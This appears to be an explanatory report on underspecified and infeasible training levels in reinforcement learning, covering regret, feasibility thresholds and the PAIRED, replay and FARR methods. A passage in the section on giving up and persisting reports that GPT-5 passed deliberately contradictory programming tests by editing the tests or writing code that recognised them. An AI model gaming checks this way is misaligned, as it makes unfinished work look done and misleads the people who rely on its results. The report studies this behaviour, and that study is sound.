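# Underspecified and infeasible tasks in reinforcement learning environments

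## Missing information and impossible tasks: the basic concepts

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by letting it act in an environment and rewarding it according to the results. The agent shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more reward. Researchers train simulated robots this way, and also language models that write code or operate software. Designers usually describe an environment with blanks in it (where the walls stand, where an object lies, how slippery the floor is) and let a program fill in the blanks afresh for each round of training. This saves labour and gives the agent variety, but the agent may lack information it needs to act well, and some ways of filling in the blanks produce a task that no agent could complete. An agent that has searched for a while without success often cannot tell which of these two problems it faces.

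### A maze with a movable goal

One example is a T-shaped maze with seven open cells. The agent starts at the foot of the stem, two moves below the junction, and each arm ends two moves from the junction. The goal is at the end of the left arm, at the end of the right arm, or in an eighth cell with walls on every side.

At each step the agent receives an observation, which is what the environment shows it at that moment, and chooses an action (up, down, left or right). Its policy is the rule that turns the observations so far into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The agent can't always determine where it is from an observation. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an image of a door, which could match many places in a building, each requiring a different action. An episode is one run from start to finish. In the T-maze, an episode ends when the agent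 reaches the goal or has made ten moves.

A reward is a number that the environment returns after an action. The T-maze can use the reward from the maze experiments in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020). An agent receives 1 − 0.9 × (moves used ÷ moves allowed) if it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. The reward is 0.64 if the agent goes straight to the goal, which takes four moves, and 0.28 if it tries the wrong arm first, which takes eight.

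The return is the total reward of one episode. Designers often shrink later rewards with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k. *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. The T-maze's reward already favours short routes, so γ can stay at 1.

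### The underspecified environment

Dennis and colleagues gave environments with blanks their standard mathematical form, the underspecified partially observable Markov decision process, or UPOMDP. "Markov" means that the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives observations instead of the state itself. The word "underspecified" refers to parameters that have no value yet. A UPOMDP is a list of eight components, ⟨A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩:

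| Component | Meaning | In the T-maze |
|---|---|---|
| A | the actions | up, down, left, right |
| O | the observations | the agent's own cell, with or without the goal's cell |
| Θ | the possible values of the free parameters | the three cells where the goal may lie |
| S | the states | the agent's cell, the goal's cell and the number of moves used |
| T: S × A × Θ → Δ(S) | the transition function, giving a probability for each next state | a move shifts the agent by one cell unless a wall blocks it |
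| I: S → O | the observation function | the part of the state that the agent sees |
| R: S → ℝ | the reward function | 1 − 0.9 × (moves used ÷ 10) on reaching the goal, otherwise 0 |
| γ | the discount factor | 1 |

Without Θ, the other seven components make up an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Choosing one value θ from Θ turns the UPOMDP into one such POMDP, a fully specified version of the environment that researchers call a level. The T-maze has three levels, one for each goal cell. *COvolve* (2026) describes the UPOMDP as a set of POMDPs, and *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) compares it to a level editor.

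The free parameters in this definition may change at every time step, so θ can stand for a whole sequence of values. Dennis and colleagues used this for a simulated hopping robot, where θ was the extra torque applied to each joint at each moment. In a maze, θ normally stays fixed for the episode. Their θ acts only through the transition function, so the state in the table has to include the goal's cell. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) also lets θ act directly on the starting state, the observations and the rewards. The two versions are nearly equivalent for a maze, but the broader one makes it easier to specify a goal that affects only the reward.

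Real level sets contain far more than three levels. The mazes of Dennis and colleagues have 169 usable cells, in which a program places the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks of wall. There are too many combinations to check by hand, and in some of them the agent cannot reach the goal. A designer could narrow Θ until only sensible levels remain, but Lanier and colleagues describe a drawback, using the example of a warehouse robot. If the range of simulated conditions is too narrow, the robot meets situations after deployment for which it never trained. A range wide enough to cover those situations probably also includes shelves that the robot cannot reach and a corridor that traffic blocks forever.

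### What the designer leaves open and what the agent is not told

In the UPOMDP, "underspecified" means that the designer has left θ without a value until someone or something picks one. The word is also used when θ has a value that the reward depends on, but the agent does not know that value. The designer's gap is in Θ and the agent's is in the observation function I, so either can occur without the other.

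Suppose the goal is at the end of the left arm and each observation includes the goal's cell. The designer left θ open, but the agent sees its value and turns left at the junction. If the goal's cell is removed from the observations, the walls, the reward and the best route stay the same, but the goal is now hidden. The agent cannot tell this level from the one with the goal on the right until it has walked to the end of an arm. Now suppose the goal is in the sealed cell. Information can then help the agent only to stop, because it cannot reach the goal whatever it knows. If the goal is visible, the first observation shows that the task is impossible. If the goal is hidden, the agent needs eight moves to visit both arms before it can conclude this, and it must also know that the goal could have been in the sealed cell.

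If the agent's observations include θ, the UPOMDP becomes a contextual Markov decision process with θ as the context, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes. Usage varies, and *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) allows the context to be either hidden or observed. *Contextualize Me* (2022) distinguishes the context, which describes which environment the agent is in, from the state, which describes the current moment. A robot might observe the exact position of every limb without observing the floor's friction. Many experiments give the agent partial information. The maze agents of Dennis and colleagues saw a window of five cells by five, so they could see a goal only once they were near it.

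Work on language-model agents mostly uses "underspecified" to mean that the agent lacks information it needs. The "observation" in this work is a written request plus whatever the agent can look up. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when the request and the available context together do not determine a single intended sequence of actions. Under this definition, "Book my usual hotel" is clear enough for an agent with access to past bookings but underspecified for one without. This report uses "underspecified task" for a task in which the agent isn't given something it needs to know what to do, and "underspecified environment" for one whose designer has left parameters free.

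Benchmark builders create underspecified tasks by removing or obscuring information in complete ones. *AM-Bench* (2026) starts from requests that supply three types of information, then makes one type ambiguous or removes it, which gives six underspecified conditions. Scoring is still based on the intended task. *LHAW* (2026) replaces complete prompts with incomplete ones and gives the agent a tool for questioning a simulated user who has the original prompt. In both benchmarks, as in the maze with a hidden goal, a definite right answer exists, the score depends on it, and the agent has to search, ask or guess.

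### Best return, regret and the feasible set

To decide whether a failure is the agent's fault, one needs to know what was possible on that level. Write U(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π on level θ, that is, its average return over many episodes. The best return on the level is

B(θ) = max over all policies π of U(π, θ).

The maximum runs over every policy, including one made for that level alone. Regret is the shortfall against it:

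Regret(π, θ) = B(θ) − U(π, θ).

For a policy that cannot see the goal, the T-maze gives these values:

| Goal cell | Best return | Return, left arm first | Regret | Return, coin toss at the junction | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of left arm | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| End of right arm | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Sealed cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the goal is in the sealed cell, every policy has zero regret because no policy could have done better. Regret can therefore distinguish levels where the agent could improve from levels where it could not, and some training methods use this by having an adversary pick high-regret levels for the agent. However, whether every policy has zero regret on an impossible level depends on the reward. In Lava World, a small grid that Lanier and colleagues built, the agent loses 1 point for every step before it reaches an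 unseen goal, up to 20 steps. Stepping into the surrounding lava ends the episode with a 15-point penalty, even if the goal is there. When the goal is in the lava, the best policy is to step in at once, and an agent that searches the safe ground until the episode ends scores −20, which gives it a regret of about 5 points.

Lanier and colleagues also supply the definition of feasibility. They choose a minimum return λ and call a level feasible if some policy reaches it:

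F(λ) = {θ ∈ Θ : B(θ) ≥ λ}.

All other levels are infeasible. Feasibility therefore depends on the choice of threshold λ. With λ = 0.5, the T-maze's two arm levels are feasible and the sealed level is infeasible. With λ = 0.7, all three are infeasible, even though an agent can walk to the goal in two of them, because the shortest route yields only 0.64. With λ = 0, all three count as feasible, even the sealed level, so the threshold must be set with care. Lava World used a threshold of −10, which admitted every goal on safe ground and excluded every goal in lava. For a simulated running robot under random pushes, the same team used thresholds of −1000, 0 and 1000, which gave three different feasible sets within one family of disturbances.

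They offer two grounds for choosing λ. A designer may know roughly what return is achievable in the real setting and not want to prepare the agent for anything worse. Or the agent's behaviour may stop mattering below some level of performance. For example, it makes little difference where a warehouse robot wanders if no path to its shelf exists. In either case, B(θ) is usually unknown and must be estimated.

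On an unsolvable level, such as the sealed cell, every policy has zero probability of reaching the goal, so the level is infeasible regardless of the threshold's exact position. Such levels can make up nearly all of Θ. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) let θ cover both a grid of rooms and the agent's instruction, and drew the two independently. Only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable, since an instruction might be to open a red door in a grid with no doors. Restricting the instructions to objects present in the grid raised the share to 83.4%. The remaining pairs could still be unsolvable for subtler reasons, such as a key the agent cannot reach, and ruling those out may require solving the task while generating it.

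A level is feasible if *some* policy does well on it, even one that in effect knows θ, so there may be no single policy that does well on all feasible levels. With a hidden goal and λ = 0.5, for example, both arm levels of the T-maze are feasible, at 0.64 each. But an agent that cannot see the goal must try one arm first, which takes at least four moves, and then needs at least four more to reach the other. Its returns on the two levels therefore add up to at most 0.64 + 0.28 = 0.92, so the lower return is at most 0.46 and no such policy meets the threshold on both levels. The coin-toss policy reaches 0.46 on each and leaves an irreducible regret of 0.18, which no amount of training would remove.

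How much return an agent loses by lacking information depends on whether it can recover from a wrong guess. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-mazes that look identical to the agent, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing. Each maze is trivial on its own, but an agent that can't tell which one it is in can guarantee an expected return of at most 0, which is a regret of 1 in each maze. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) gives a milder case, in which the agent searches a gridworld for an unseen goal that stays in the same place for six episodes of 15 steps. The upper limit on return is set by a policy that knows where the goal is. A policy that searches systematically falls short of that limit in the first episode but matches it from the second, because it has found the goal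 by then.

### Giving up too early and carrying on too long

An agent that meets both feasible and infeasible levels can make two opposite errors. It can give up on a task it could have done, or persist with one that cannot be done. In the T-maze with a hidden goal, an agent that stops after finding one arm empty makes the first error if the goal is in the other arm. An agent still pacing the corridor on its tenth move, after visiting both ends, makes the second. The maze's reward does not discourage such persistence, because a failed episode receives a reward of 0 however it ends.

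Agents can learn to give up if many of their training levels are impossible. When Lanier and colleagues trained agents in Lava World on randomly placed goals, most of which were in lava, the agents learned to jump straight into the lava and never looked for the goals they could have reached.

Persistence may only waste effort, but in agents with more freedom of action it can turn into cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the automatic tests of programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions, for instance by requiring both 4 and 5 as the output for the same input. A program that follows the instructions cannot pass such tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 still passed them in 54% of the larger software tasks with contradictory tests, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them. If the reward is given for passing the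 tests, these tasks are feasible, because policies that cheat can earn the maximum reward. They are infeasible only under the reward that the designer intended. Any claim that a level is infeasible therefore assumes a reward function that gives no credit for cheating, an assumption that the formulas leave out.

An agent can avoid giving up on feasible tasks by always acting, or avoid cheating on infeasible ones by always declining, but either habit makes the other error as frequent as possible. The agent needs to tell the two kinds of task apart and abstain when a task is infeasible, by declining, reporting that the task cannot be done, or asking for what is missing. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on matched pairs of tasks, where the correct response was to act on one and abstain on the other. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the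 tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for abstaining. Some of the failures on the doable tasks were probably lapses of skill rather than refusals, so if anything the figures understate how far these agents lean towards acting.

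## How random, worst-case and regret-based training treat unsolvable levels

Some rule has to set θ before each training episode. If Θ contains unsolvable levels, that rule determines how much of the agent's training goes to them. Dennis and colleagues called the task of devising such rules unsupervised environment design. They write a rule as a function Λ from the agent's current policy π to a probability distribution over levels, so the distribution can change as the agent improves.

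### Three ways to choose a level

Domain randomisation, a common technique in robotics, draws θ uniformly from Θ regardless of the agent's policy π. Worst-case (minimax) training uses an adversary that looks for the level where the agent's return U(π, θ) is lowest, while the adversary in regret-based training looks for the level where the agent's regret is highest.

Decades earlier, decision theorists compared the same rules for choosing an action without knowing how probable each state of the world is. In reinforcement learning, the action corresponds to a policy and the state of the world to a level. Laplace's principle of insufficient reason treats all states as equally likely and favours the action with the best average outcome, which corresponds to training on uniformly drawn levels. Wald's maximin principle favours the action whose worst outcome is least bad, which corresponds to worst-case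 training. Savage's minimax regret favours the action whose largest regret is smallest.

The agent's own task hardly differs between the three. It tries to raise its return on the level it has, and because B(θ) doesn't depend on the policy, a higher return there also means lower regret. What differs is which levels it gets. Suppose Θ contains only three:

| Level | Best return | Agent's return | Regret | Chance under random choice | Chance under worst-case choice | Chance under regret-based choice |
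|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |

The worst-case adversary picks the unsolvable level, because no return is lower than 0. The agent gets 0 there whatever it does, so it learns nothing, the level's return stays the lowest, and the adversary picks it again in the next round. The regret adversary picks the hard level. If the agent's return there rises to 0.95, its regret falls to 0.05 and the adversary picks the easy level next. It doesn't pick the unsolvable level as long as the agent has any regret on another level.

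When levels are chosen at random, a third of the episodes take place on the unsolvable level. The share can be far larger in a real level set, as it was when Furelos-Blanco and colleagues drew grids and instructions independently. If every failed episode returns 0, the main harm is wasted computation. Penalties make the harm worse, as they did for the Lava World agents that learned to jump into the lava. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that most training methods struggled with a simulated two-legged walker that loses 100 points for falling over. They suspect that too many of the possible terrains were useless for learning, and that agents facing such terrain may learn to stay upright without trying to walk.

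The regret adversary avoids the unsolvable level only because it uses the correct best return there, B(θ) = 0. If it used a best return of 1 everywhere, the three scores would be 0.1, 0.7 and 1, and it would choose the unsolvable level, as the worst-case adversary does. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem with a simulated robot that had to drive to a goal. They scored each level as 1 minus the agent's solve rate, which is close to true regret if every level has a solution. Training on high-scoring levels matched their best method when they drew only solvable levels. It did poorly when they also drew unsolvable levels, because those got the top scores.

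### When minimising regret solves every solvable level

Dennis and colleagues proved that minimax regret has a property that the other two decision rules lack. Their Theorem 1 supposes that every achievable return counts either as a success, between S_min and S_max, or as a failure, between F_min and F_max, and that every success beats every failure. It then requires that neither range be as wide as the gap between them:

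S_max − S_min < S_min − F_max

F_max − F_min < S_min − F_max.

Finally, there must be a single policy that succeeds on every solvable level. Under these conditions, any policy that minimises worst-case regret also succeeds on all of those levels.

The proof considers a policy that succeeds on every solvable level. Let C = S_min − F_max. On a solvable level, this policy's regret is at most S_max − S_min, because it succeeds but may not get the highest possible return. On an unsolvable level, its regret is at most F_max − F_min, because every policy fails there, though some may get a higher return. Both bounds are below C, so any policy that minimises worst-case regret must keep its regret below C on every level. Failing on a solvable level would give a regret of at least C, so a policy that minimises worst-case regret must succeed on every solvable level.

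The condition on failures is there because of unsolvable levels. Suppose success earns 1, giving up at once earns 0, and a long search that finds nothing earns −10. Always giving up has a regret of 1 on solvable levels and 0 on unsolvable ones, while always searching has a regret of 0 on solvable levels and 10 on unsolvable ones. If the agent can't tell the levels apart before searching and has only these two options, giving up is the minimax-regret policy. The regret adversary would also send a searching agent to the unsolvable level, where its regret is greatest. In Lava World, a slow success can even score less than a quick jump into the lava.

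The condition on successes prevents a different sacrifice. Take a maze with ten moves and the same reward as the T-maze. The goal is either one move away behind a one-way door, or four moves away in the other direction, and the agent can't see which. Trying the door first earns 0.91 if the goal is there, but 0 if it isn't. Going the other way first earns 0.64 if the goal is there, and otherwise leaves enough time to walk back and go through the door, for 0.19. That cautious policy always succeeds, yet its worst regret is 0.91 − 0.19 = 0.72, against 0.64 for the policy that tries the door. Of the two, minimax regret therefore picks the one that sometimes fails. (A weighted coin toss between them lowers the worst regret to 0.34, but still misses the far goal about half the time.)

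The maze experiments of Dennis and colleagues used this reward, which gives successes between 0.1 and nearly 1. Theorem 1 does not cover these experiments because that range is wider than the gap between failure and the lowest success, which is only 0.1. Replacing the factor 0.9 in the reward with any number up to 0.5 would satisfy both inequalities.

Even with suitable rewards, maximin and insufficient reason can choose a policy that fails where success was possible. An example for maximin has two levels, with success possible only on the first. Policy A scores 0 on both levels, while policy B scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second. Maximin prefers A, which never succeeds, because its worst score is higher than B's. Minimax regret prefers B, because its worst regret is 1 and A's is 100.

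The principle of insufficient reason treats all levels as equally likely, so it ranks policies by their average score. Suppose there are five levels, and one policy scores 75 on each, which counts as success. Five rival policies each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, which is different for each rival. Every rival averages 80, so ranking by average selects a rival, even though that rival fails on a level that another policy can solve. The steady policy has a worst regret of 25, and each rival has one of 100.

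The last condition of Theorem 1 requires a single policy that succeeds on every solvable level. No such policy exists when levels that look alike need different actions, as in the pair of T-mazes from Beukman and colleagues.

### How PAIRED estimates regret with a second agent

In place of the unknown B(θ), Dennis and colleagues used the return of a second agent. They named the method Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, or PAIRED. The protagonist is the agent they want to train, the antagonist is the second agent, and the adversary is a third learned policy whose actions build levels. Each round of training has five steps:

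1. The adversary builds a level. In the maze it places the agent, then the goal, then one block of wall at a time. Before each placement it observes the unfinished maze, the step number and a random vector that lets it vary its designs.
2. The protagonist plays several episodes on the level.
3. The antagonist plays several episodes on the same level.
4. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's highest return minus the protagonist's average return.
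5. Reinforcement learning updates all three policies. The adversary and the antagonist receive the estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler version of the last step, in which both agents maximise their own returns and only the adversary maximises the difference between them. This is nearly equivalent for the protagonist, because it cannot affect the antagonist's return.

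On the unsolvable level from the table, both agents get a return of 0, so the regret estimate is 0 and the adversary gets no reward. On the hard level, the estimate is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 if the antagonist reaches the goal with a return of 1 at least once. A level that neither agent has yet learned to solve also scores 0, so PAIRED cannot distinguish it from an impossible one. Using the antagonist's best episode instead of its average helps somewhat. If both agents solve a level half the time, the difference between their averages is 0. With four episodes, however, the antagonist has a 94% chance of at least one success, so the estimate based on its best episode averages 0.44.

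The bonus for speed also pushes the adversary towards easy levels at the start. Suppose the protagonist fails in two mazes that allow 100 moves. If the antagonist solves one in 10 moves and the other in 80, its returns are 0.91 and 0.28, so the adversary gets more reward from the short maze. Once the protagonist can solve short mazes, the adversary has to build longer ones to get any reward. Dennis and colleagues expected this to produce a curriculum, a sequence of levels that gets harder as the agent improves.

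Their Theorem 2 concerns the point at which training would stop changing the policies. In a Nash equilibrium, none of the three policies can do better by changing alone. Theorem 2 also requires that the adversary and the antagonist cannot do better by changing together. The protagonist's policy then minimises worst-case regret. Dennis and colleagues prove this by treating the adversary and the antagonist as one player, whose gains are the protagonist's losses, and applying the standard minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games.

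Without the stronger requirement, Dennis and colleagues could show only that at equilibrium the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. This can be true even if the protagonist fails on many solvable levels. For example, the adversary might build only empty rooms, which both agents cross perfectly, though neither can open doors. The adversary would gain nothing by adding a door, because both agents would fail, and the antagonist would gain nothing by learning to open doors while no level has one. All three could stay like this indefinitely. Neither this result nor the one that uses the stronger requirement guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium.

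### The 2020 experiments

Dennis and colleagues trained maze agents in all three ways and tested them in mazes that a person had designed and that the agents had never seen. The hardest two, named Labyrinth and Maze, have long winding routes. The agents solved these shares of their attempts:

| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Worst-case | 10% | 0% |
| Random levels | 0% | 0% |

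Each figure comes from 50 attempts, ten from each of five training runs, so 18% means nine successes. The differences were smaller in simpler tests, such as an empty room, where all three kinds of agent did well. During training, PAIRED's adversary built mazes with longer and longer routes to the goal, and the protagonist learned to solve them. Agents in worst-case training ended up solving routes about as long as agents trained on random levels did. Using a population of agents and adversaries in worst-case training did not change that.

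In a second experiment, an adversary applied torque to the joints of a simulated hopping robot and could overpower it if strong enough. To give worst-case training a chance, the team first capped the adversary's torque at a tenth of the robot's strength, raised the cap to the robot's full strength over 300 rounds of training, and then removed it. With the cap gone, the worst-case adversary drove the robot's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible without a cap, because a robot that can't hop under any policy produces no regret. When the team later changed the robot's mass and the floor's friction, the PAIRED agent performed better than the agent from worst-case training.

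Worst-case training can still work if someone limits the adversary by hand. For example, POET, a 2019 system that evolves terrain for a two-legged walker, keeps only terrains on which the walker's return is between 50 and 300, according to Parker-Holder and colleagues. This removes both hopeless and trivial terrains, but the designer has to know in advance what returns are reasonable, and the walker's range can't be reused for a maze.

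### Learned generators against stored levels

Later experiments confirmed that worst-case training performs poorly, but not that PAIRED beats random levels. Jiang and colleagues pointed out that in 2020 the random generator could place only 25 wall blocks, while PAIRED's adversary could place 50. When both could place 50, PAIRED did worse than random levels, because random mazes with that many blocks are complex enough to teach an agent a good deal. With 25 blocks each, the average test return over eight mazes was 0.4 for random levels, 0.2 for PAIRED and 0.0 for worst-case training. The smaller number of blocks therefore probably explains much of the reason for the random levels' zeros in the 2020 table.

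The best result in that comparison, 0.6, came from Prioritized Level Replay, which has no learned generator. It keeps a store of levels with high scores. In some episodes it draws a new random level, lets the agent play it, scores it, and stores it if its score is higher than the lowest in the store. In the others it replays a stored level, favouring those with high scores. The score is a substitute for regret, computed from the agent's own episodes. If it were true regret, an unsolvable level would score 0 and drop out after one visit.

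Jiang and colleagues improved the method by training the agent only on stored levels and using new ones just for scoring. The agent then learns from less data, but it never trains on an unsolvable level unless a scoring error puts one in the store. They also showed why training on new levels weakens the method's theoretical guarantee. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share p of training comes from the store, the agent's worst-case regret at equilibrium is within 2(1 − p) of the lowest possible. This margin is 0 when p = 1, but when p = 0.5 it is 1, the full range of returns, so the bound guarantees nothing.

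Random generation still depends on luck to find good levels, so Parker-Holder and colleagues developed ACCEL, which makes small random changes to stored levels. It starts from empty rooms and adds, removes or moves a few things at a time. An edit can seal off the goal, so the program scores each edited level before storing it. In mazes of 51 by 51 cells, far larger than any in training, ACCEL agents succeeded in 53% of attempts, while agents trained by replay without edits succeeded in 25%. Agents trained with PAIRED, worst-case training or random levels all failed.

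PAIRED seems to struggle mostly because its adversary is hard to train. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* explains that the adversary must set more than 169 parameters in a maze before it gets any reward, while both agents keep changing. In the maze experiments, the adversary tended to settle on a narrow range of designs. In a car-racing task, it found simple tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist could not, and kept producing them while the protagonist learned almost nothing. Those tracks were all solvable and the regret on them was real, but high regret shows that an agent could do better on a level, not that it can learn from that level now. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) criticize regret as a guide to training for the same reason in *PACE*.

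Two changes to PAIRED raised its mean solve rate over 12 test mazes from 0.24 to 0.59, compared with 0.64 for replay. One rewarded all three policies for keeping their choices varied, and the other trained the protagonist to imitate the antagonist. The reward alone raised the rate to 0.45, while imitation alone lowered it to 0.18. On the car-racing task, a version in which the two agents imitated each other did better than replay.

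Some methods still draw levels at random and keep the useful ones. Yuan and colleagues fill their store of levels from a random generator and score each level by how much a trial update on it changes the agent's parameters. On unfamiliar mazes, their agents scored 0.964 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.808 for the strongest competing method. But when Rutherford and colleagues had four robots navigate at once, existing regret-based methods did no better than training on random levels.

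Learned generators have an advantage in larger and more complicated mazes. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, added a locked door and a key to the maze. The agent can ignore both in most random levels, so a random generator rarely produces a level that teaches it to use the key. In mazes without doors, a generator that built the whole maze in advance had already done much worse than every other method. They therefore had the generator build each part of the maze only when it came into the agent's view, so that the generator received the reward for that part soon after building it. This version matched replay in ordinary 13 by 13 mazes, beat it once there were keys and doors, and extended its lead at 17 by 17 and 21 by 21. It also took about four times as long to train, so replay may still be better for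 small mazes.

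## Penalising the adversary for infeasible tasks

Regret keeps an adversary away from unsolvable levels only if all policies do about equally badly there. It also doesn't always lead the adversary to the level where the agent does worst. Suppose the agent earns 0.4 on one level where 0.5 is possible, and 0.7 on a second where 1 is possible. The regret adversary picks the second level, because the agent falls short by 0.3 there and by only 0.1 on the first. A designer who has to guarantee a minimum return would rather train on the first level, as long as a return of 0.5 is acceptable.

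Lanier and colleagues therefore kept worst-case training but changed the adversary's reward. In their method, Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning (FARR), the adversary is still rewarded when the agent's return is low, but it receives a large penalty for choosing a level whose best achievable return is below the threshold λ. They presented FARR at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022.

### The constrained game and the penalty C

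Let σ be the adversary's mixture of levels, that is, a probability distribution from which it draws θ. The game that FARR is meant to solve is

min over σ, max over π, of the average of U(π, θ) for θ drawn from σ,

where σ may give positive probability only to levels in F(λ), the feasible set. Nobody can impose that restriction directly, because F(λ) is unknown at the start. FARR lets the adversary choose any level and changes the score instead:

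U_λ(π, θ) = U(π, θ) if B(θ) ≥ λ

U_λ(π, θ) = C if B(θ) < λ.

The adversary receives −U_λ, so it loses C on an infeasible level. Formally, the agent gains what the adversary loses, but on an infeasible level it gains the same C whatever it does, so the penalty does not affect which action is best. Lanier and colleagues train the agent on the environment's ordinary reward, without C, and use U_λ only to work out which levels the adversary should choose. Penalising the agent for failed attempts would be different, because it would change which actions are worth taking.

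The penalised game has the same solutions as the constrained one if C is larger than any return the agent can get. The adversary's loss is then less than C on a feasible level, whatever the agent's policy, and exactly C on an infeasible one. If at least one level is feasible, the adversary can therefore always do better by choosing it over an infeasible level. No equilibrium includes an infeasible level, and removing all of them leaves the constrained game. Making C even larger doesn't change the solutions. Lanier and colleagues used 50 for Lava World, where no return is above 0, and a million for simulated robots.

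### The cabinet game

Their smallest example has a robot that must fetch a bowl. The adversary hides the bowl in a left cabinet, in a middle cabinet that is harder to reach, or in a locked cabinet on the right. The robot can't see where the bowl is and only decides whether to try. It pays a penalty if it tries and fails. The threshold is λ = 1 and the penalty on the adversary is C = 500. The other numbers in this table are illustrative:

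| | Left | Middle | Locked, original game | Locked, with FARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tries | 3 | 2 | −5 | 500 |
| Robot doesn't try | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

If the robot tries with probability q in the original game, the adversary can put the bowl in the locked cabinet, which limits the robot's expected payoff to −5q. This is negative unless q is 0, so the robot never tries in any equilibrium, even though it could succeed at two of the three cabinets.

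With FARR, the adversary loses 500 if it puts the bowl in the locked cabinet, whether or not the robot tries to get it. The adversary does better with the middle cabinet, where the robot earns only 2 by trying. That is still more than the 0 the robot gets for staying put, so in equilibrium the bowl is in the middle cabinet and the robot always tries.

Regret gives an answer between these two. With the same illustrative payoffs, a robot that always tries has a regret of 5 at the locked cabinet, and one that never tries has a regret of 3 at the left cabinet. The robot minimises its largest regret by trying in three episodes out of eight.

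Always trying is right only if the bowl will be within reach after deployment, which Lanier and colleagues assume. If the bowl is always in either the middle cabinet or the locked one, trying is not worthwhile when it is in the locked one more than 2/7 of the time. FARR prevents an agent from giving up on feasible tasks. But because it removes infeasible levels from training, the agent gets no practice at recognising them or stopping early, so FARR does not reduce the effort wasted on them.

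### Lava World

In Lava World the agent has to choose between giving up and spending time searching for its goal. The grid is five by five, and the goal can be in any of the 24 cells other than the agent's starting cell. The agent loses 1 point per step, for up to 20 steps, and 15 points for entering the lava. With λ = −10, only goals on safe ground are feasible. The calculations below assume that the agent starts next to the lava and loses exactly 15 points for a step into it.

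Jumping into the lava immediately then earns −15 wherever the goal is, while searching for a goal that is in the lava earns −20. An adversary in worst-case training can therefore always put the goal in the lava, and the agent's best response is to jump. Neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Lanier and colleagues' agents learned to jump in immediately.

With goals drawn at random, the agent's best choice depends on the share p of goals that are on safe ground. Let s be the average cost of finding such a goal. Searching loses ps + 20(1 − p) points on average, and jumping loses 15. Searching is better when

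p > 5 ÷ (20 − s).

The agent could also search for a while and then jump, but after more than five steps it loses less by waiting for the episode to end. Some illustrative search costs give these break-even shares:

| Average cost of finding a safe goal | Share of safe goals above which searching is better |
|---|---|
| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 8 | 42% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 15 | never |

Random training also taught agents to jump, because most goals were in the lava. For an agent that searches well and needs only 5 steps, jumping is the better policy only if more than two-thirds of the goals are in the lava. But an agent at the start of training doesn't search well. If it wanders for 15 steps on average before finding a safe goal, jumping is at least as good even when every goal is safe. Agents may therefore learn to jump before they learn to search, and then they no longer collect the experience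 that would correct this.

Regret training did better, and its adversary chose mostly safe goals but still included some lava goals. A searching agent has a regret of 5 on a lava goal, so the adversary gains from choosing one whenever the agent's regret on safe goals is below 5. Regret also ranks safe goals differently from return. Suppose the agent finds a goal on its tenth step, for a return of −9. Its regret is 9 if the goal was one step from the start and 6 if it was four steps away, so the adversary favours nearby goals that the agent overlooks. If the aim is to maximise the agent's worst return on safe goals, both cases are equally bad.

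These rewards break the conditions under which Dennis and colleagues proved that minimising regret solves every solvable level. A success scores between 0, for a goal next to the start, and −19, for a goal reached on the last step. A failure scores between −15 and −34, the lowest score being for an agent that wanders for 19 steps and then enters the lava. The conditions require the lowest success to be above the highest failure by more than the width of either range, but here it is 4 points below. Counting only returns of at least −10 as successes does not help much, because the gap is then 1 point and the successes still spread over 10.

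A reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else would meet both conditions. If the agent had time to visit every safe cell, minimising regret would then also produce an agent that finds every reachable goal. FARR's advantage over regret in Lava World therefore depends on a reward that penalises some failures much less than others. Designers can't always use a binary reward, though. A running robot's return rises smoothly with distance, with no natural threshold between success and failure.

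With FARR, the adversary no longer benefits from placing the goal in lava, so it varies the goal's position among the safe cells. It can't always choose the same cell, because the agent would go straight there. The agent can't search in a fixed order, because the adversary would always choose the last cell. In equilibrium, both therefore randomise. Of the four training methods, FARR gave the highest worst-case return on safe goals.

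### Growing a population of policies and levels

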